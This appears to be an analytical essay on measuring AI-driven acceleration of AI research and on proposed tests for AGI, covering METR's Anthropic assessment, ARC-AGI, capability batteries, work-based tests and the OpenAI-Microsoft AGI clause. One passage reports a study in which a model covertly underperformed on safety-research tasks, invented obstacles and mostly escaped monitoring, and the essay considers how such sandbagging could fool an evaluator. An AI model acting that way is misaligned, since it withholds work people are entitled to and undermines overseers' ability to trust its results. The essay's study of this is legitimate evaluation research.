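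METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that merges the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

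METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

That 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all the progress. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. The added AI assistance would then account for 0.72 out of 1.9, or about 38% of current progress. This does not mean that the models could have made 38% of the progress without the staff.

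OpenAI's November data seem to fit a doubling less well. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, pointed out that researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code per person had also risen steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. This should lower confidence in METR's estimate a little, if the two companies work in similar ways. But the number of experiments may depend on how many computers are available, and researchers would still make faster progress if they ran the same number of better experiments.

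Partial automation also has a built-in limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the speedup could not exceed five. At Anthropic, Claude already produces code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

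### Clark's milestone and later forecasts

Clark, who works at Anthropic and co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", by which he means a frontier model that trains the next version of itself with no people involved. He puts the chance at 30% by the end of 2027. He expects a demonstration with smaller models sooner, because they cost less and fewer people have worked on them. If there is no such system by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix.

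Clark's milestone resembles the design criterion, but a system could meet either one without meeting the other. The successor only has to be a new version of the model, so it need not be an AGI. A frontier model could also reach the milestone by following a training recipe that people had perfected, with slightly more data than last time. Conversely, a system could design an AGI of a completely different kind without ever training its own successor.

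Forecasters predicted earlier dates after METR's assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also moved its dates earlier. In all its individual forecasts, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast.

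These dates are not independent, since several of the forecasters drew on the same few months of data from one company. Extending a trend also assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work already automated, and research taste may not be. But forecasters have lately underestimated progress just as often as they have overestimated it. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

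### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics argue that people still do the most important part of the work. They say a system that can carry out any experiment but cannot tell which ones are worth doing is a very good assistant and will not drive progress alone. Anthropic takes this objection seriously and admits that nobody knows whether present training methods can produce good research judgement.

Anthropic and Clark both reply that AI rarely advances through flashes of genius. Important new designs, such as the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers build something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at that. This is a convincing reason to expect continued acceleration, but a weaker reason to expect AI to design an AGI, because nobody knows whether reaching AGI requires another idea as important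 as the transformer.

Clark thought that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas. He pointed out that AI had produced no more impressive flash of insight since Move 37, a famously unexpected move that the Go program AlphaGo had played ten years earlier. He did see preliminary signs of creativity. For example, mathematicians had set a version of Google's Gemini to work on about 700 open problems. It solved 13, and they considered one solution interesting. His assessment is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. It is no longer plausible that AI systems only recombine familiar ideas. But a computer can check a proof quickly,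 while the only sure way to check a new design for a frontier model is to train the model.

Another objection is that AI companies have a financial interest in optimism about self-improving AI, since startups that promise it have been raising very large sums. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) collects reactions to Anthropic's essay, including one from the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found in it "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing" as well as sincere belief. The financial interest is a good reason to prefer outside measurements like METR's, but it does not make the companies' figures false. Anthropic published the unflattering 20% result as well as the 64% one.

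### Who counts as the designer

The design criterion requires a yes-or-no answer about a single system, which these measurements don't provide. Building a frontier model takes people, other models and large amounts of computing power, and there is no natural way to divide the credit among them.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's researchers would make 1 unit of progress a month without AI, and 1.9 with it, while the AI working without them would make 0.1. Taking away the AI costs 0.9 units. Taking away the researchers costs 1.8. The two losses add up to 2.7, which is more than the total, because each side makes the other more productive. One convention from economics, the Shapley value, averages what each side adds when it comes first and when it comes second. It gives the AI

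(0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5

and the researchers the remaining 1.4. This is a fair way to share a bonus, but it says little about whether the AI can design anything by itself. For the design criterion, the number that matters is the 0.1. METR's figures are about the 0.9, and nobody has published a comparable estimate of what a company's AI would achieve with no researchers at all.

An examiner who wanted that number would have to see what the AI produced without human staff. A fair test would also have to account for the fact that no human engineer could make a frontier model alone. One workable rule would let the candidate use everything a human team could use, including published research and copies of itself, but allow no human advice after the initial assignment. An anchor test would then score how capable the resulting model was, and somebody would still have to decide how high a score counts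 as designing an AGI.

The rule would also have to set a budget. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November. The same model may fail with a small budget and succeed with a huge one, because more money lets it run more copies and try more ideas. Whoever paid for the computers would then deserve part of the credit for the success.

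### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

An outside examiner would have trouble even without these choices, because most of the relevant evidence belongs to the companies. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers cannot check whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

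Anthropic's public and private estimates also differed. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

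Companies have reasons to misstate how close their AI is to building a successor. Overstating it may attract investors, while understating it may spare a company from its own safety rules. Public tests could settle the matter, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. METR had earlier found that Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

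Current systems may also do less AI design work than they are capable of. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, they gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it.

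In the story that I. J. Good recalled, the machine openly refuses to design its replacement, so an examiner would know that the test had not measured its ability. A machine that quietly does poor work looks like one that lacks the skill, so it would fail the design test and nobody would suspect that the result was wrong. OpenAI's comparison suggests a partial remedy, which is to set the same design task under several descriptions and take the best result. This works only if the model does its best under at least one description, and a model with doubts about building an AGI might hold back under all of them.

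## Other operational definitions of general intelligence

Researchers have proposed several definitions of general intelligence that include a way to measure it, or at least an outline of one. An examiner who needs an anchor test for a newly designed machine might borrow one of these measures. Most people should be able to pass a good anchor test, since humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence. The test should also be hard to pass just by training a system on similar questions.

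### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the most general definition. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter collected informal definitions from psychologists and other experts. They condensed these into one idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

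Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*.

The symbols mean the following:

- *π* (pi) is the agent, the person or machine whose intelligence is in question.
- *μ* (mu) is an environment, which is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. One example is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins money for a correct guess.
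- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
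- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for all environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favour agents that try simple explanations first, and IQ tests do the same. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

Legg and Hutter show that their measure ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost everywhere. A program that also looks two steps ahead does better still. In one of their examples, it climbs a playground slide for the ride down, while a short-sighted program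 stays at the bottom and collects a smaller reward. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment it might be in and every possible future. No computer can run AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still place this kind of agent at the top of the scale of machine intelligence.

The formula cannot serve as an anchor test. Nobody can calculate Υ, because no procedure can work out *K* for every environment, so an examiner could only estimate Υ from a sample of environments. The formula also gives no score at which AGI begins. Legg and Hutter did not know the human score, which would be the obvious threshold. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since the human brain is specialised for human senses. If people did not, a threshold at the human level might admit fairly simple programs.

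The score also depends on the programming language the examiner uses to measure program length. Changing the language can add at most the length of a translator between the two languages, but even a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they admit they have no elegant solution. The problem is a special case of Majumdar's result that generality depends on the mix of tasks.

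### Efficiency at learning something new

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough programming or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much it has practised. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently.

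Its tests are called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score depends on both finishing and using few actions.

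ARC Prize now runs the test in two ways. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up, the "provider adapter", uses the developer's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
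| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's standard scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and for Claude in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The other two figures are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the set-up. Claude's 97.7% presumably comes from the adapter, because it is so far above Claude's standard score.

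Claude leads in the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so which model looks more intelligent depends on the set-up. The set-up also affects the score more than how long the model thinks. Across levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up and at least 96.7% with the adapter.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in an official set-up that discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it, while ARC Prize wanted identical conditions for every company. Identical conditions are better for comparing models, but the adapter seems fairer for an anchor test, provided it contains no help with particular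 games. The examiner wants to know what the whole system can do, and a person would also play badly if they forgot every thought they had not written down.

ARC Prize compared the models with about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This median covers only the people who finished the level, so the typical player did worse than it suggests. ARC Prize also says humans can solve every game, but this does not mean that any one person can solve them all. For ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people tried each task, and at least two had to solve it. A task that eight out of ten people failed could therefore count as solvable by humans, and a pass mark near 100% might exclude most individuals.

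ARC Prize keeps its test tasks secret so that developers cannot train on the answers. But testing a model that runs on a company's computers requires sending the tasks to those computers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the private tasks. Secrecy also cannot stop a developer from making thousands of similar games for a model to practice on. The number of actions the model takes in the test would then measure how quickly it learned the test game, but not how much prior experience it had, which Chollet's definition also counts.

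ARC Prize does not consider passing its own test sufficient for AGI. It says of GPT-6 Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop also wrote that evidence for calling the model AGI was lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which would bring its tests closer to the design criterion.

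### A battery of ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty colleagues took a different approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with a battery modelled on human intelligence tests. The battery has ten parts, worth ten points each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
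- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Both models are old, so these scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The breakdown by ability still helps an examiner see which abilities are missing. Examiners could replace any questions that developers had trained on with new ones of the same kinds, but developers could still train on the ten kinds of question.

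GPT-5's score of zero for memory depends on a disputable rule. The examiners switched off external tools such as search, arguing that these could mask a weakness. But they let the model write out its reasoning before answering, which also uses one ability to make up for another. People use diaries to help them remember, and we don't exclude the diaries when judging their intelligence. A future AGI might consist of a language model and a database that are useless on their own, and it would fail under this rule because of how its parts are arranged.

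Requiring 100 points would also fail many people. A deaf person would lose points for hearing. Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but his IQ remained above average. He would have done very badly on one of the ten parts, yet he was plainly generally intelligent. Most people are also not well educated in every subject the battery covers. An anchor test based on the battery would need a lower pass mark.

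The theory behind the battery groups human abilities whose test scores rise and fall together. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews older criticisms of this method. Scores that rise together may have a common cause, but other explanations can fit the same data. Psychologists have also tended to check intelligence tests against other intelligence tests, and in 1923 Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is "what the tests test". The groups are even less reliable for machines. GPT-5, for example, was excellent at mathematics but unable to remember anything new, a combination few people have.

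### Levels instead of a single threshold

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and her colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. They rate a system on performance and on generality, and measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
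| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10% |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

In 2023, Morris and her colleagues proposed a scale for rating both narrow and general AI systems. They rated Deep Blue a "virtuoso" narrow system. To reach a given level as a general system, an AI has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. They rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", which is level 1, and thought that level 2 came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

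Almost no one would reach level 2, because the candidate is compared with a different group of skilled people for each task. A typical translator is at the median in translation, but far below the median accountant in accounting and the median programmer in programming. An examiner who wanted most people to pass would have to use level 1 or compare the candidate with the general public.

The scale also does not include a test. Morris and her colleagues left the tasks to a future benchmark that would keep adding new ones. Whether developers could train to that benchmark would depend on how quickly it added tasks and how much they differed from the old ones. Until somebody builds it, the levels are a way of reporting results from a separate anchor test.

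### Tests of paid work

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. No single person could get a perfect score. The list of jobs must be fixed at a particular date, because if machines took over bookkeeping and people moved to other work, bookkeeping would drop off the list and the machines' score would fall although their abilities had not changed.

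Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, instead proposed a single task in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI would get $100,000 and a few months to make a million dollars on an online retail platform. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing, though a person could open the bank account and sign contracts. Most people would fail this test, and a developer who entered a thousand copies of an AI might get one success by luck. Suleyman intended the test to detect what he called "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI at which AI can achieve complicated goals with little supervision, rather than to measure intelligence.

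In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which is explicitly meant to test for AGI. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, receives a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate without announcing it beforehand. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

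Ng's test is closer to an anchor test than the other work tests are, because a developer cannot train a system for a job that the judge has not yet chosen, and the training period tests whether the system can learn. But one job is only one sample, and Ng does not say how many jobs a system should face. Most people would also fail the comparison, since a call-centre operator with two days of bookkeeping training would do the work worse than an experienced bookkeeper. Comparing the AI with human beginners given the same training would solve this problem.

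Nobody seems to have run Ng's test in full, but the Remote Labor Index partly overlaps with it. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the index from 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, video animation and game development. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

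The best system scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

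Nobody has published how well one person would do on all 240 projects. An architect who tried to animate a film and program a game would probably score well below 41%, even with plenty of time. By that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 is already broader than almost any individual, though it still falls short of a professional on most of the projects. The index has no pass mark for AGI.

A high score would also not show that an AI could hold a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. An employee also has to find out what a client really wants, remember what went wrong last month and notice problems that nobody has mentioned. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's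 standard for an employee, even though two led its index of general capabilities. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but this is some evidence that success on separate projects overstates how well a system could do a whole job.

Training for a work test does less harm than training for a puzzle, because the work is useful in itself. If a developer hired thousands of freelancers to produce practice projects, an AI trained on those projects might really become good at animation and architecture. But a system that needs a new collection of examples for every job doesn't learn efficiently, even if it can do many jobs, so it would meet Nilsson's criterion but not Chollet's.

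### Fixed tests, open tests and pass marks

Developers can gain an advantage on a fixed test without cheating. Ng observes that AI teams end up tuning their models to published tests at least indirectly. Suppose a team makes 100 versions of a model, each of which would get half of all possible questions right, and tries them on the same 100 questions. By luck alone, the best version will typically score about 62 or 63. If the team releases that version and reports its score, it will overstate the model's ability, even though it never trained the model on the answers.

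Legg and Hutter compare defining intelligence to defining randomness. A sequence of digits is random in the strict sense if it has no pattern at all, but statisticians can check for only a limited number of patterns. If they defined a random sequence as one that passes those checks, somebody could construct an orderly sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. This is good advice for intelligence too, but following it means giving up on defining intelligence by a practical test.

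An open test like Ng's avoids the problem by letting a judge invent new tasks, but its results then depend on the judge. The same system could pass with a judge who chooses call-centre work and fail with one who chooses film editing. Using many judges would even out these differences, but several days of work for each judge would be expensive, and the average would still reflect what the judges consider important. A compromise is to write a large secret collection of tasks, draw from it at random after the developer has finished training, and never use a task twice. The results would then depend less on any one judge, though they would still depend on the choices of whoever wrote the collection.

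A separate problem is whether the pass mark for AGI should require a high total or a good score on the weakest ability. Suppose one system scores ten on nine parts of Hendrycks's battery and zero on the last, while another scores eight on every part. The first has the higher total, 90 against 80, but the second has no serious gap. The scores alone cannot settle which requirement to use. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", a name that describes an uneven profile like the first system's. Chen and his colleagues, who think that AI already has human-level intelligence, accept such gaps, while Hendrycks and his colleagues do not.

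The pass mark should be low enough that most people reach it and high enough that Deep Blue does not. That leaves a wide range, and reasonable people can set the mark at different points within it.

### Values in the definitions

Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues argue that such choices are political and ethical as well as technical. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that calling something intelligent both describes and praises it, as calling it healthy does. Anyone who decides which abilities count as intelligent therefore also decides which abilities are worth having.

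OpenAI's definition counts only economically valuable work, so it excludes looking after a parent without pay. Morris and her colleagues wanted to include things that people value for other reasons, but they left out physical tasks without explaining why. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, by contrast, proposed a physical test in which a machine has to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value judgements in definitions, but they object to presenting them as technical decisions and want the people AI affects to take part in making them.

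They are right that the choice of tasks expresses values, but the results are still matters of fact. Once people have agreed that making coffee counts, whether a robot can make it does not depend on anyone's values. Their argument matters most when a company both chooses the tasks and profits from the verdict, and less when an examiner states the tasks openly and lets readers judge whether they care about them.

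A more drastic response is to stop using the term "AGI". Ajeya Cotra avoids it in favour of more specific milestones, and Suleyman introduced a new term for the stage that interested him. Ng complains that "AGI" has become a term of hype that misleads students choosing a subject and chief executives choosing investments, but he wants to keep the term and give it a better test. The argument for dropping the term is that little information would be lost. An employer, for example, learns more from being told that a system matched professionals on 41% of a set of freelance projects than from being told that it is not yet AGI.

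But people would still want a word to distinguish a machine that can learn almost any job from Deep Blue, and a replacement would probably lead to the same disputes. Dropping the word would also be harder for supporters of the design criterion, because the criterion uses it to describe what the machine must design.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large business deal depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the changes in how the two companies planned to decide whether AGI had been achieved.

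OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but that definition was too vague for a contract. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

This profit target would not work as a test of general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, much of it from software that matches advertisements to searches and is not an AGI. A generally intelligent system, meanwhile, might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. No person could pass the test, and a developer could work towards it by improving its sales. The target did suit a contract in one respect, because accountants can estimate profits better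 than they can judge whether a system is intelligent.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The change replaced a measurable target with the panel's judgment, and it addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the procedure were unchanged.

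Two months later they amended the agreement again. Under the terms Microsoft announced, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* has the same wording. Willison and The Verge both infer from this wording that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, but the inference is natural because the payments and the licence now end on fixed dates. Neither company appears to have announced a further change by early December 2026.
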